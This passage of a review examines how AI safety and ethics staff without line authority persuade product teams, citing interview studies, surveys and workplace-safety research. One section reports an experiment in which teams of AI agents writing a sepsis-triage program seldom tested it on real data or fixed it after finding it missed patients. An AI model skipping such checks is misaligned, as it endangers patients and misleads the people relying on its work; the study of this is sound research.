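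The inference is plausible, though, because much of a safety lead's influence depends on particular people. The lead knows which engineer the others listen to, and the product manager remembers that the lead's last warning was right. If the product manager moves to another division, her successor takes over her formal duties but doesn't remember that warning and isn't used to waiting when the lead asks. Safety teams change too. Neel Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher and ended up running a team because its lead stepped down a few months later.

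### Relationships, one team at a time

Dave looked for the people with the most influence within a product team. He then worked with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who had to be there when he presented his results. This can work even if most of the team is indifferent, because the influential members hear the evidence first-hand and can answer colleagues' doubts later.

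Winning over product teams takes a lot of time and goodwill. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she was supposed to contact engineers but couldn't do so too often or take up too much of their time. Staff in her position have to ration their requests, so they may not mention a minor problem in case a bigger one turns up next month.

Working closely with engineers can also make safety work worse. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with people who attack generative AI systems to find their flaws. One participant said testers who know how the developers trained a model look for the bugs this training suggests, and become less creative. A safety lead who gets on well with the engineers may get flaws fixed more easily but be more likely to miss those the engineers haven't thought of.

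Good relations mostly help with requests the other person can grant. A friendly engineer can run an extra test or remove some bad data. In the launch example, that engineer might agree to add monitoring but couldn't postpone the launch. Stanford HAI reports that ethics teams sometimes asked management to delay a launch to fix a problem, and that the manager in charge refused. According to Ali, this happens because product teams can ignore an ethics worker who approaches them as an equal. The refusals fit the prediction that authority lent by a manager fails when a hold is costly, although these managers may never have lent the ethics team any authority.

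### Starting with the willing

Ethics staff in Ali's study spent more time with product teams that cared about the work, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. This makes sense for a small group, because an hour with a willing team is more likely to change a product.

A team's willingness to work with a safety lead may have nothing to do with how risky its product is. Suppose a lead has time for four of a company's ten product teams and picks the four that answer emails. All four may accept every recommendation while the two riskiest products launch without review. A lead who works only with volunteers also cannot set a rule that every team must follow.

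Ali and colleagues learned of one such unwilling team from Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said he had never needed to. In his view, a small team couldn't audit all the company's products, and each product team already had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

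Siva is right that a small central team can't check everything. His answer also shows that a director may learn little about problems nobody on his teams has to look for. The researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer. Six replied, and only one had. Their answers suggest that some product managers who seem to ignore the ethics staff may not know those staff exist, though six acquaintances are not a sample of the industry.

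There is little other evidence from the product side. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studies product managers' ethical decisions about generative AI, and its interview guide covers work with fairness teams before launch and personal incentives to use AI responsibly. Interviews with both sides of the same dispute would be even more useful. An ethics worker may think a manager rejected a request because of the deadline, while the manager may remember a vague request with no evidence behind it.

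### Tools and forms

Safety leads can't attend every meeting, but they can give teams tools and processes to use without them. Some staff in Ali's study focused on automated tools that product teams could run easily. The professionals whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also tried to create standard processes and tools for reuse. A tool lets one piece of work serve many teams, and it can stay in use after a reorganisation separates a safety lead from friends on those teams.

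Someone has to build and maintain the tool, and an engineer still has to decide what to do with the result, as in the question about 80 or 85 percent. A fairness toolkit can show that a model makes more errors for one group than for another, but it can't determine whether the company should accept the difference. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) argues more broadly that researchers who design ethics tools for technology workers usually leave out the organisational politics that limit what those workers can do. For example, an excellent toolkit is little help to an engineer who has no time to use it before launch.

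A few participants in Ali's study worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the answers showed a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Stanford HAI gives bail and sentencing as examples. It says that if the product and ethics teams find a potential for unfair treatment, the ethics team stays involved from start to finish. Participants generally liked this arrangement. They did not expect a checklist alone to change a product, but they thought it could bring the product to experts' attention.

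Ali favours such formal processes but warns that product teams may tick the boxes for steps they are willing to take and ignore the harder questions. Safety staff also need a senior leader to make a form compulsory. Once it is compulsory, they no longer depend on persuasion alone to get a review.

Dropping an AI system altogether is the hardest outcome to achieve with any ethics tool. Several participants recalled an ethical problem where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature. A team can record that conclusion on a form, but someone still has to give up the project.

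### Borrowing the team's own goals

Kate almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team. She learned the team's jargon and said she was there to help make a better product, a goal she found everyone could support. This framing avoids accusing the team and lets it treat her request as part of its usual work. Ethics staff also asked product managers to pay for new data or fairness tests from their project budgets, which is easier if the work counts as quality control.

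In return, the safety lead accepts the product team's standard of proof. James's group had to find evidence that the company, whose business depended on user engagement, would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. The company's data systems made such evidence hard to collect, and he saw none during his internship. Without it, the company kept putting engagement first. This approach therefore makes it hard to ask for a change that would lower an important metric, even if the harm is serious.

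Someone once advised Dave to persuade the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the company's North Star metrics, and Dave thought this would have changed everything. It would at least have given product managers a reason to spend time on the problem. But it would also have encouraged them to improve the number in the easiest way, which is a risk if the metric captures only part of what fairness means.

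### Law, reputation and senior sponsors

Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff could also advance their work by presenting it as a response to regulation. A legal duty gives a product manager a reason to act even if she disagrees with the safety lead, and she can cite it to explain a delay to her boss. Participants in Ali's study agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics more seriously, particularly if it came with fines.

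Citing the law only works for requests that a law plausibly covers. Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, said that unclear law made it harder to get support. Even a clear law may require the wrong thing, and some participants worried about a uniform rule that would force every platform to collect demographic data about its users. A lead who relies on the law also invites the product team to ask the company's lawyers for the minimum it must do, and then needs another argument for anything beyond that.

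Reputation is a less demanding standard than it may seem. Ahlawat and colleagues describe staff who used a crisis to press their case, and a scandal can make an executive listen to someone she has ignored for months. But her attention may fade when the news coverage does, and a company can protect its reputation by doing slightly better than its worst competitor. A participant in *Organization Matters* described the aim as being only "the second least" compliant company on AI safety.

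A senior sponsor can settle a dispute that the safety lead would lose alone, but doing so uses up some of the sponsor's standing with other executives. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch, because people at the top had no incentive to help. A sponsor is also of limited use against an executive of equal rank, such as the chief scientist in the launch example.

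### The dispute over the business case

Ahlawat and colleagues accept that business reasons, such as product quality and legal compliance, help staff to get things done, but argue that the result is a "minimum viable ethics", a play on the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Staff who rely on these reasons have little to say about a moral problem that neither breaks a rule nor makes the product worse.

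A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men illustrates the problem. Employers buy the tool, and applicants have no say in the purchase. If employers notice that they are missing good candidates, the bias is a product quality problem and the team will probably fix it. If they are satisfied with the people they hire, the business case for fixing it is weak, even though the harm to the women is the same. The law may help, but only where it applies and someone is likely to enforce it.

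Talking only about better products may also cause a problem for the lead over time. Colleagues may come to think that improving products is the lead's job. If the lead then asks for a change that will lose money, the lead may seem to be going back on an agreement. Neither study tested whether this happens.

Kate's approach still has a good defence. An ethics worker without authority who insists on moral language may change nothing, and a fix helps the people harmed by a biased model whatever the company's reason for making it. Staff can also use the business case for most requests and still make a moral argument for the few that need one. The objection has more force against a company whose staff have no other way to get a decision. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that future regulation could narrow the gap by turning more ethical problems into business problems.

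Another defence of small changes is that, once accepted, they build the lead's standing to ask for larger ones. A product manager who has seen the lead fix something quickly may answer the next email sooner, and an engineer who has learned to run one fairness test may not mind running another. The interviews support this for ordinary cooperation, but they don't include a case where a series of small successes helped a lead secure a costly hold on a product.

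This may not happen often, because a lead who begins with willing teams builds standing where they need it least, and a reorganisation can wipe it out. The kind of success also matters. When a lead correctly predicts a failure that the team doubted, the team learns something about the lead's judgement. That is more relevant to deciding whether to accept a three-week delay than knowing that the lead is pleasant to work with, which is what a team learns from accepting a change that takes no effort.

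Ali and colleagues are hopeful that ethics staff can gradually change their companies, but they base this on studies of reformers in other kinds of organisation and warn against relying on individuals. A single interview of about an hour can't show how a relationship develops from a first small request to a large one. Deng and colleagues call for research that follows teams long enough to see whether new practices last, though they note that access to practitioners is still hard to get.

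### The risk to the person who objects

When a company has no established way to stop a launch, someone has to try on their own initiative. Sam said that pushing loudly to slow a launch was risky because the process didn't provide for it. She would have had to go over her colleagues' heads to senior leaders.

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left partly because of the pressure. He expected that if a problem came up close to a launch or afterwards, he would be the one to notice it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. He also thought the people who had to tell a team to cancel its product were often too junior to make that decision.

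Ali and colleagues found that the burden may be heavier for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, and she felt obliged to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening. She also faced hostility and had to respond diplomatically because of her position. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of what could happen to them.

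These accounts are good evidence that staff feel at risk, since several were nervous even about an anonymous interview. They don't show how often companies punish people who object. The people with the most to fear may have declined to take part, which would make the problem look smaller than it is, while those who left unhappily may have been more willing to talk. Either way, the fear affects safety, because executives can't act on warnings that worried employees decide not to give.

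Some companies have since promised protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promises of anonymous reporting and no retaliation, from its safety policy as it stood before a 2026 rewrite. Such promises could help an employee who sees the company break its own rules, but they would do less for someone like Dave, whose job was to give a team bad news in person. Some of Ali's participants suggested paying an "ethics champion" bonus to teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. The bonus would reward teams for listening, which might make it less risky to bring them bad news.

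### Safety staff at frontier developers

Research interviews with safety staff at frontier developers are scarce. In August 2026 Deng and colleagues still listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places that researchers needed to study. Some staff have spoken publicly. In December 2025 the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence. In the transcript, which 80,000 Hours published, Shah said that his opinions were his own. But he spoke under his own name and his colleagues could listen, so he was less free to describe losing an argument than Ali's anonymous participants.

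Shah's main obstacle is that it is hard to change a model without breaking something else. Google's Gemini has to follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such constraints with a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A change that makes it safer can affect the other constraints in unexpected ways, so developers make only a few safety changes at a time, even though they care about safety. Shah advises people who want a change to treat the company as "apathetic" and to spell out exactly what it should do and why this won't harm its other goals.

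This resembles the standard of proof James faced, since the person asking for safety has to show that it won't harm the product too much. But Dave thought product teams' fears of a worse model were mostly unfounded, whereas Shah thinks the side effects are real. Both may be right, because the fixes Dave recommended may have been easier to isolate than a change to a large model that one company uses for many purposes. OpenAI asks something similar of its safety group. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the group is to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

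One way to meet this demand is to add a filter outside the model instead of changing the model itself. Shah said that DeepMind can update such filters much more easily than the weights, and can aim them at particular prompts or problems. In the launch example, the safety lead might propose a filter that recognises a series of small requests adding up to a break-in. If it worked and took one week to build, the launch could go ahead on time. Shah warned that filters can't solve everything. A lead who always offers the least disruptive fix may also have trouble explaining why the next problem needs five weeks of retraining.

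Safety teams can also win over product teams by doing the work themselves. Shah said that his team usually knows what needs doing but finds it harder to get the change into the product, so it increasingly needs software engineers who will take an obvious improvement and see it through. This spares product teams some of the work that makes them refuse. It wouldn't have suited everyone in Ali's study, where some product teams tried to hand all the work to ethics staff who lacked the product teams' knowledge of the model.

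Shah also described a case where safety staff don't have to win the same argument before each launch. DeepMind tests every model before launch to see whether it will, for example, incite violence or help to write a suicide note, and he said the company won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. He has less faith in public promises about future conduct, because a company can rewrite a commitment it wants to escape. He gave the example of Anthropic softening the language of its safety policy in later versions, though he thought those changes were probably good because the best safety measures change as research advances.

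## Reviews and surveys of recurring coordination problems

The two interview studies covered about 50 people in total, so the obstacles those people described could be peculiar to a few companies. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development.

### The review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases by keyword, looked through the first 300 results of each query in databases for other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed papers that used interviews, surveys or similar methods with people who work on AI in industry. Two of the nine researchers annotated the papers and sorted the findings into themes. The other seven tried out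 the themes on a handful of papers.

The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average. Another 28 studies used surveys, averaging about 200 respondents, and 26 used workshops. Besides the two controlled experiments, three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask them about it.

Counting papers can show that a problem is widespread. Researchers have reported since 2019 that responsible AI work gets low priority at both large companies and start-ups, so a few badly run firms can't account for it. But the count doesn't measure how often safety staff succeed. Suppose the safety staff at one company win nine disputes out of ten. A researcher who asks them about obstacles will hear about the one they lost, and the resulting paper will be added to the 120. To work out a success rate, someone would have to list all the requests that safety staff made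 over a period, including those that product teams granted without objection, and record what happened to each.

The finer counts also need some care because at least one is inconsistent. Deng and colleagues say in one place that 130 of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, and in another that about 38 percent did.

Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. One of the five, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote Microsoft's 2020 report on Fairlearn, one of several fairness toolkits whose wider use the review counts as progress. These ties might make the researchers more generous to companies or to their own field, though their main finding is unflattering to Microsoft and its competitors. A bigger limitation is that they stopped collecting papers in August 2025, so the review covers none of the research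 on the incidents of 2026. Most of the studies it does cover concern older systems that make predictions.

### Each team thinks another is responsible

In the launch example, the research team may expect the product team to use a filter to catch requests split into small steps, while the product team expects the research team to train the model to refuse them. Both may assume that the safety lead is handling the problem.

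Some of the 25 product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* made this kind of assumption, mostly at larger companies with many specialised teams. One of them, Peter, said he trusted his colleagues to have approved a product because so many teams were involved before it reached the market. Earlier studies found that engineers and designers looked to product managers for ethical decisions, but these product managers looked to their own superiors, so everyone in such a chain can believe that someone else is dealing with the issue.

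Appointing a safety lead can worsen confusion about who is responsible for a flaw, because it gives other teams a good reason to think that safety is someone else's job. The lead then has the responsibility but doesn't manage the engineers who could do the work. The chief scientist could assign the flaw to a particular engineer, but the safety lead has to find a team that agrees the flaw is its own. Any team that accepts it takes on work its manager hasn't planned for.

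Ownership can be just as unclear between companies. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to check its AI service for bias but needs personal data held by a customer that built an application on the service. Line authority helps less here because the company's managers cannot give orders to the customer's staff. A contract requiring the customer to cooperate would help a manager and a safety lead equally.

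An experiment with AI agents, language models that can run code and edit files on their own, suggests that one owner with real power works better than shared responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers). Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on these data.

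With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Neither telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety nor having them review one another's work closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked well with three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined such a lead with a written safety specification for the whole system.

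The experiment used AI agents rather than employees, and the gap was only about one point for one of the five models and five points for another. All five were Anthropic models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The safety lead in the experiment could repair any part of the program without asking, which few human safety leads can do. The result therefore supports giving the owner of a problem the power to fix it, but it doesn't show that naming an owner helps when that owner can only make requests.

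### Someone else's schedule and budget

Responsible AI staff often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, this left staff with time for only a superficial check for bias. Involving outside experts is even harder. In two of the studies, plans to have specialists help evaluate a model failed because the timelines didn't match and there was too little money to recruit them, although the responsible AI teams were keen to involve them.

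A rushed test can leave the safety lead worse off than no test. Suppose the launch plan allows one week for safety testing, but a thorough search for harmful requests split into smaller parts takes three. The testers spend their week on single requests, which the model refuses, and the launch team records that the model passed. If the lead later asks for more time, the head of product can cite that result, whereas without a test she would have had to admit that nobody knew whether the model was safe.

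A short schedule also leaves the lead with less information to offer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority requires knowing something the boss does not, and the lead is more likely to have such knowledge after three weeks of testing than after one. Whoever decides how long testing takes, the head of product in the launch example, therefore has some control over how strong the lead's case will be.

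If the head of product has doubts of her own, she can move the date or take money from another part of the project. She will have to explain herself to customers and to her boss, but she doesn't need a colleague's consent to look into a problem before she knows whether it is serious. The safety lead does need consent, and has to ask for it when the evidence is weakest. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI work into the product reviews and launch gates that companies already have. This helps the safety lead if it reserves time for the tests, but not if the product team schedules the gate for the last afternoon.

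### Policy, design and engineering staff

A policy might forbid a model from giving "meaningful help" with a break-in. An engineer has to know which break-ins to test, how many attempts to allow and what success rate counts as meaningful. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people with backgrounds in ethics, law and design often struggled to provide such detail. Engineers and data scientists often had no training in explaining the results of a fairness test to managers or compliance staff. Some product managers and user researchers who tried to plan fairness tests said they had underestimated the work involved.

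People who have a tool may still misunderstand what it measures. In a 2023 study by Balayn and others, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant or whether they suited the case. The same model can score well on one metric and badly on another, so a team that runs them all can usually find one that makes its model look fair. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people with responsible AI tasks often lack the expertise for them. Deng and colleagues give the same rough number for their separate finding about priority.

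Whoever turns a general rule into a test decides much of what the rule means in practice. If a policy leaves "meaningful" undefined and an engineer sets the threshold at success in half of all attempts, the engineer has real authority over that part of the policy. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), nine of the 26 interviewees said that technical staff or subject experts helped to interpret fairness requirements, and only four mentioned supervisors, project managers or government authorities. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that this work falls to whoever is building the system.

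If an engineer misreads a rule, a manager can tell the engineer to run the test again. A safety lead who doesn't manage the engineer has to ask for the second test as another favour, and the product team may feel that it has already done what the lead asked. Vague rules therefore cause more trouble for the lead than for a manager. The lead can avoid some of this trouble by getting written agreement on the test, and on what result would justify a delay, before anyone runs it. Some researchers have developed shared forms for this kind of problem, such as the impact assessment that Bogucka and others (2024) worked on with developers and compliance specialists so that both groups could use it.

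### Too few people for the number of teams

Many of the studies describe responsible AI teams as badly understaffed. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to model building first, and people with design or policy skills are especially scarce on responsible AI work. Those who get such posts often have little job security. Even senior managers who work on responsible AI often use their hiring budgets for product and model development. Deng and colleagues found that papers from 2024 and 2025 reported some improvement, as companies created more dedicated posts, but large staffing gaps remained.

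Understaffing does more damage when the staff also have to persuade people. Suppose three safety specialists have 12 weeks to review 18 launches, and each review takes one person two weeks. The reviews take 36 person-weeks, which is exactly the time they have. If each review takes another week to find and persuade the right people, they can finish only 12. Either six products then launch without review, or all 18 get a hastier one. A manager who could order the changes would save most of that extra week.

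Line managers can also make up for a shortage of specialists by giving some of the work to others. The head of product could have each of her teams run a basic safety test, so that the specialists can focus on the hard cases. The specialists can suggest this too, but product teams may not do it when they are busy preparing their own launches.

The shortage can cause people to leave, which makes it worse. Several studies describe practitioners who burned out after taking on work beyond their formal jobs, and others who watched colleagues choose work with more resources. Departures and reorganisations also break up some relationships with product teams. Start-ups have even more trouble finding time for responsible AI work, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team. In a very small company, though, the person worried about a model may sit next to the person who decides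 whether to launch it, which reduces the need for coordination.

### From volunteers to specialists

These posts were still new in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about their work on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One said colleagues responded to concerns about fairness by asking, "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by investigating possible bias in models about to launch. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had produced results.

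Most interviewees hoped companies would one day require a responsible AI review before releasing a new feature. Some also wanted product teams' performance targets to include responsible AI, because at the time they had to describe their own responsible AI work in terms such as clicks and new users.

The demand for a veto came from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after the interviews. Several of the 13 groups, each with four to six people, wanted people at many levels to be able to stop an AI system, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. Under their proposal, nobody could overrule a decision to stop. This goes well beyond the veto in the launch example, because even the chief executive would have to accept the decision. It would also let any one of many people end a project, which may be why companies have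 been slow to adopt the idea. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and some came from universities, government and civil society, so their wishes may not have been typical of company staff.

Since 2023, researchers have found more specialists and more routine procedures. Deng and colleagues cite fairness specialists with their own testing procedures, and companies that have replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists and internal audits. Researchers mostly interviewed different people in the earlier and later periods, so part of the change could come from who took part. Vaast (2025) avoided this by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important, though this change in attitude may not have changed whose views prevail in decisions.

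The new routines mostly help staff find and record problems. Some companies have created oversight committees, but the review boards that researchers have studied are rare and often lack clear authority. Deng and colleagues also warn that a company can adopt roles and procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing its products. They compare this with the growth of human resources departments in response to American anti-discrimination law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that compliance procedures in that case could become separated from real reform. Responsible AI specialists in 2025 were less likely than volunteers in 2019 to be asked whose job the work was, but they could still be overruled on product launches.

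### What surveys ask about responsibility

Surveys could measure who is responsible for a safety problem and who has the authority to decide on it, but they have mostly covered related topics. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) used 39 questions to grade companies by the maturity of their responsible AI work. A company at the lowest level has limited awareness and no plans, and one at the third level has basic governance. The researchers focused on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so the least interested companies are probably missing. The grades indicate whether a company has a process, but they are much less useful for learning who prevails when the process produces an unwelcome result.

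The survey in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, published in June 2026 with funding from Google, comes closer to addressing the question of ownership. Its 303 respondents worked in product management or related jobs and used generative AI. About half were product managers, and only a fifth worked in information technology, so the results apply more to ordinary companies that use AI than to the few that develop the most capable models.

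About 77 percent of respondents said that they or their teams had trouble because it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like, 46 percent lacked resources or tools, and 37 percent lacked incentives. The 77 percent figure may be too high, since 27 percent of respondents reported no difficulties, and the two add up to more than 100 percent.

Only 17 percent said that expectations, or the relevance to their own role, were unclear. This figure may understate how often ownership is unclear, because someone who is confident that another team handles the problem has no reason to choose that answer. Peter, who trusted his colleagues to have approved everything, might not have chosen it. A better test would be to describe a particular flaw to several people on the same product and ask each of them who has to fix it. If they named different teams, ownership would be unclear even if none of them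 felt any doubt.

The survey also found that people at companies with a policy on generative AI were more likely to adopt responsible practices. The largest difference was for adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The researchers describe this as a fourteenfold increase in likelihood, but their figure of 14.44 is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43 percent of people with one did, or about nine times the rate. The policy may not have caused the difference, because a company that takes the risks seriously is likely both to write a policy and to test its systems.

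Thirty percent of respondents had tested for fairness or bias, 25 percent had audited a generative AI tool, and 14 percent had done adversarial testing. These figures show how many people ran a check, but their teams may have launched the product regardless of the result.

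## Studies of safety professionals in other industries

Factories, power companies and construction firms hired safety staff long before AI companies did, mostly as advisers. Workplace safety staff try to prevent injuries and illness among employees, while process safety staff in refineries and chemical plants try to prevent explosions and leaks. Neither group usually has authority over the line managers who run the site. Researchers have studied workplace safety staff for decades, so their findings can show whether difficulties like those of AI safety leads fade as a profession matures.

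British law strengthened safety advisers' position without putting them in charge. According to Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 required companies to bring in experts to help them manage safety. Hale and Booth, who wrote a history of the British profession, said this gave safety staff a "legal hook" for their advice. An international network of safety associations later described the profession's tasks and skills. It deliberately avoided the title "safety manager" because that might have suggested that line managers could hand over their responsibility for safety. Managers at an AI company that appoints a safety lead could likewise treat safety as that person's responsibility instead of their own.

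Line managers also tend to ask for advice late. Researchers in Québec found that managers regularly consulted safety staff on technical questions but rarely before choosing which machinery to buy. In a 2008 French survey, 44 percent of safety professionals said they were shut out of management committee meetings, 45 percent felt isolated, and only 2.5 percent felt at ease negotiating with management. These findings are old and come from different countries, but ethics staff in technology companies gave interviewers similar accounts of product teams that came to them after training a model.

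### Challenge, authority, influence and alliance

Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed research on what shapes a safety professional's job. They covered more than 100 publications from 30 years and identified 25 factors. Nine are institutional, such as the law, the company's financial goals and the way it measures safety. Four are individual, such as the professional's own beliefs and understanding of risk. The other 12 concern relations with colleagues, which the researchers divided into four kinds:

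| Kind of relation | Factors in the review | What it could mean in the launch example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Speaking up, constructive questions, whistle-blowing | The lead asks the head of product how she knows that users won't find the flaw |
| Authority | Senior management, the safety system, decision rights | The lead cites a company rule against launching a model with this flaw |
| Influence | Relationships, interpersonal skills, organisational context | The lead first convinces an engineer whom the launch team trusts |
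| Alliance | Line managers, frontline workers, business processes | The lead and the product team plan the fix together and put it in the launch schedule |

The same person may need all four, and they can conflict. A lead who has spent months building an alliance with the product team may hesitate to challenge that team in front of the chief executive. The review doesn't rank the factors by importance, and it found too little empirical research on what safety professionals do to rank them reliably. Five years later, *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) reported that such research was still scarce.

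### Advisers who also draw the line

*Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) reports how safety professionals at an energy company described themselves. They considered relationships more important than authority, and interpersonal skills more important than technical ones. They also insisted that line managers were responsible for safety.

Yet these professionals felt morally obliged to decide what was safe. When a manager rejected their advice, they could cite the law or company policy to force a decision, but they believed that doing so would damage the relationship and weaken their influence later. Two of the researchers discussed the same conflict in *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work. They said that safety staff value being involved but need authority for some of their work.

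Safety coordinators on Danish building sites, whose role is required by law, said they tried to suggest solutions that let production continue but also felt a duty to stop unsafe work. The researchers who interviewed them called this a tension between being "the policeman" and "the pleaser".

An AI safety lead who asks for a hold after months of helping with small fixes is in a similar position. However, the energy company interviews show what safety staff believe about influence, and this may differ from what changes a manager's decision. Staff with little authority may have learned that relationships work better, or they may value relationships because they have nothing else to rely on.

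### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work from the safety of work. Safety work is anything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training sessions and risk assessments, while the safety of work is the prevention of injury. A company can do more safety work without reducing injuries, and it can make work safer through a change nobody would list as safety work, such as buying a quieter machine because it is cheaper to run.

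They see safety work as primarily a performance, meaning that it also serves social and political purposes. An audit can reassure a regulator or a customer, and a manager who opens a meeting with a talk about safety shows employees that the company cares. These purposes can be legitimate, but an activity that serves them well may continue for years without making anyone safer.

Provan, Rae and Sidney Dekker then looked for this pattern in practice. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), they interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher watched safety professionals at work for more than 240 hours. They sorted the professionals' tasks into four categories. Administrative safety work deals with rules and records, demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the company is safe, social safety work expresses the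 company's commitment to safety internally, and physical safety work changes the conditions in which people do their jobs.

These professionals concentrated on the first three. Provan and colleagues report no work aimed at reducing risks to workers, and say that physical safety work was organisationally difficult for safety staff. Many of the professionals could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. As a group, they were closely aligned with line management, whose goals took priority over the safety staff's advice, and they did not use safety research to guide their work.

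Safety advisers' lack of authority may partly explain this. An adviser can write a procedure or run a training session without stopping a machine, but replacing the machine requires the site manager to spend money and lose production time. So an adviser who wants to get something done will often choose procedures or training. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that physical safety work was the hardest kind to do.

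The same could happen in an AI company. A safety lead can complete 40 model assessments in a quarter without delaying any launch. If the lead recommends retraining a model after three of them and the product teams decline each time, the lead has done a lot of safety work without making the models safer. The count of 40 looks good in an annual report, and the lead may come to value it because they control it.

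The ethnography needs careful interpretation. It covered only twelve people, and Provan and colleagues analysed the data using the four categories from Rae and Provan's own theory, which made it easier to find what the theory predicts. Some administrative work also has delayed benefits. For example, a record of every warning the lead gave may seem useless until an executive asks whose warnings proved right. Still, watching people for months is a better way to learn what they do all day than interviewing them once, which is how researchers have collected most of the evidence on AI ethics staff.

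Van Wassenhove and colleagues examined how managers' expectations shape the work of safety professionals. They found that regulation made managers more interested in demonstrating compliance. Managers passed this expectation on, and safety professionals concentrated on protecting the company from prosecution. Stricter law therefore does not necessarily move safety staff towards physical work, and AI safety leads who hope that new laws will strengthen their position may get more influence over documents than over models.

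### Tactics that safety staff use on managers

Safety staff who need a manager's consent can ask for it in many ways. Madigan, Way and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, surveyed 385 safety professionals about the tactics they used on decision-makers and how well those worked. The survey drew on a standard list of 11 tactics, including:

- rational persuasion: using facts and logic to show that a request makes sense
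- inspirational appeal: linking the request to the other person's values or hopes
- legitimating: citing a law, a policy or someone in authority
- exchange: offering something in return
- coalition: getting others to support the request
- pressure: making demands or threats, or simply nagging

Safety professionals who relied more on rational persuasion and inspirational appeals reported more success in influencing managers, while those who relied more on legitimating and exchange reported less. The professionals' experience, the size of the organisation and how advanced its safety management was also made a difference.

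A survey of this kind can't establish that a tactic caused the success. Safety staff with thoughtful managers may both present more evidence and win more often, while those with dismissive managers may have to fall back on the law. In later research by the same team, managers with a command-and-control style seemed to prompt harder tactics, such as pressure and legitimating.

*How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021) reports how Australian safety professionals described their attempts to influence managers above them. They mostly began with rational persuasion, often a detailed business case. If that failed, they most often turned to coalition, which means enlisting other people's support, and some turned to legitimating, which means citing a policy or regulation. Madigan adds in her summary for practitioners, *Tactics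 to influence*, that legitimating worked better as a follow-up than as a first tactic.

The order in which people use these tactics affects the survey results. Suppose a safety lead makes 100 requests and wins 60 of them with evidence alone, then cites company rules in the other 40 cases and wins ten. Legitimating succeeds 25 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for rational persuasion, but it won ten requests that evidence had not. Legitimating may have a poor reputation partly because people use it in harder cases.

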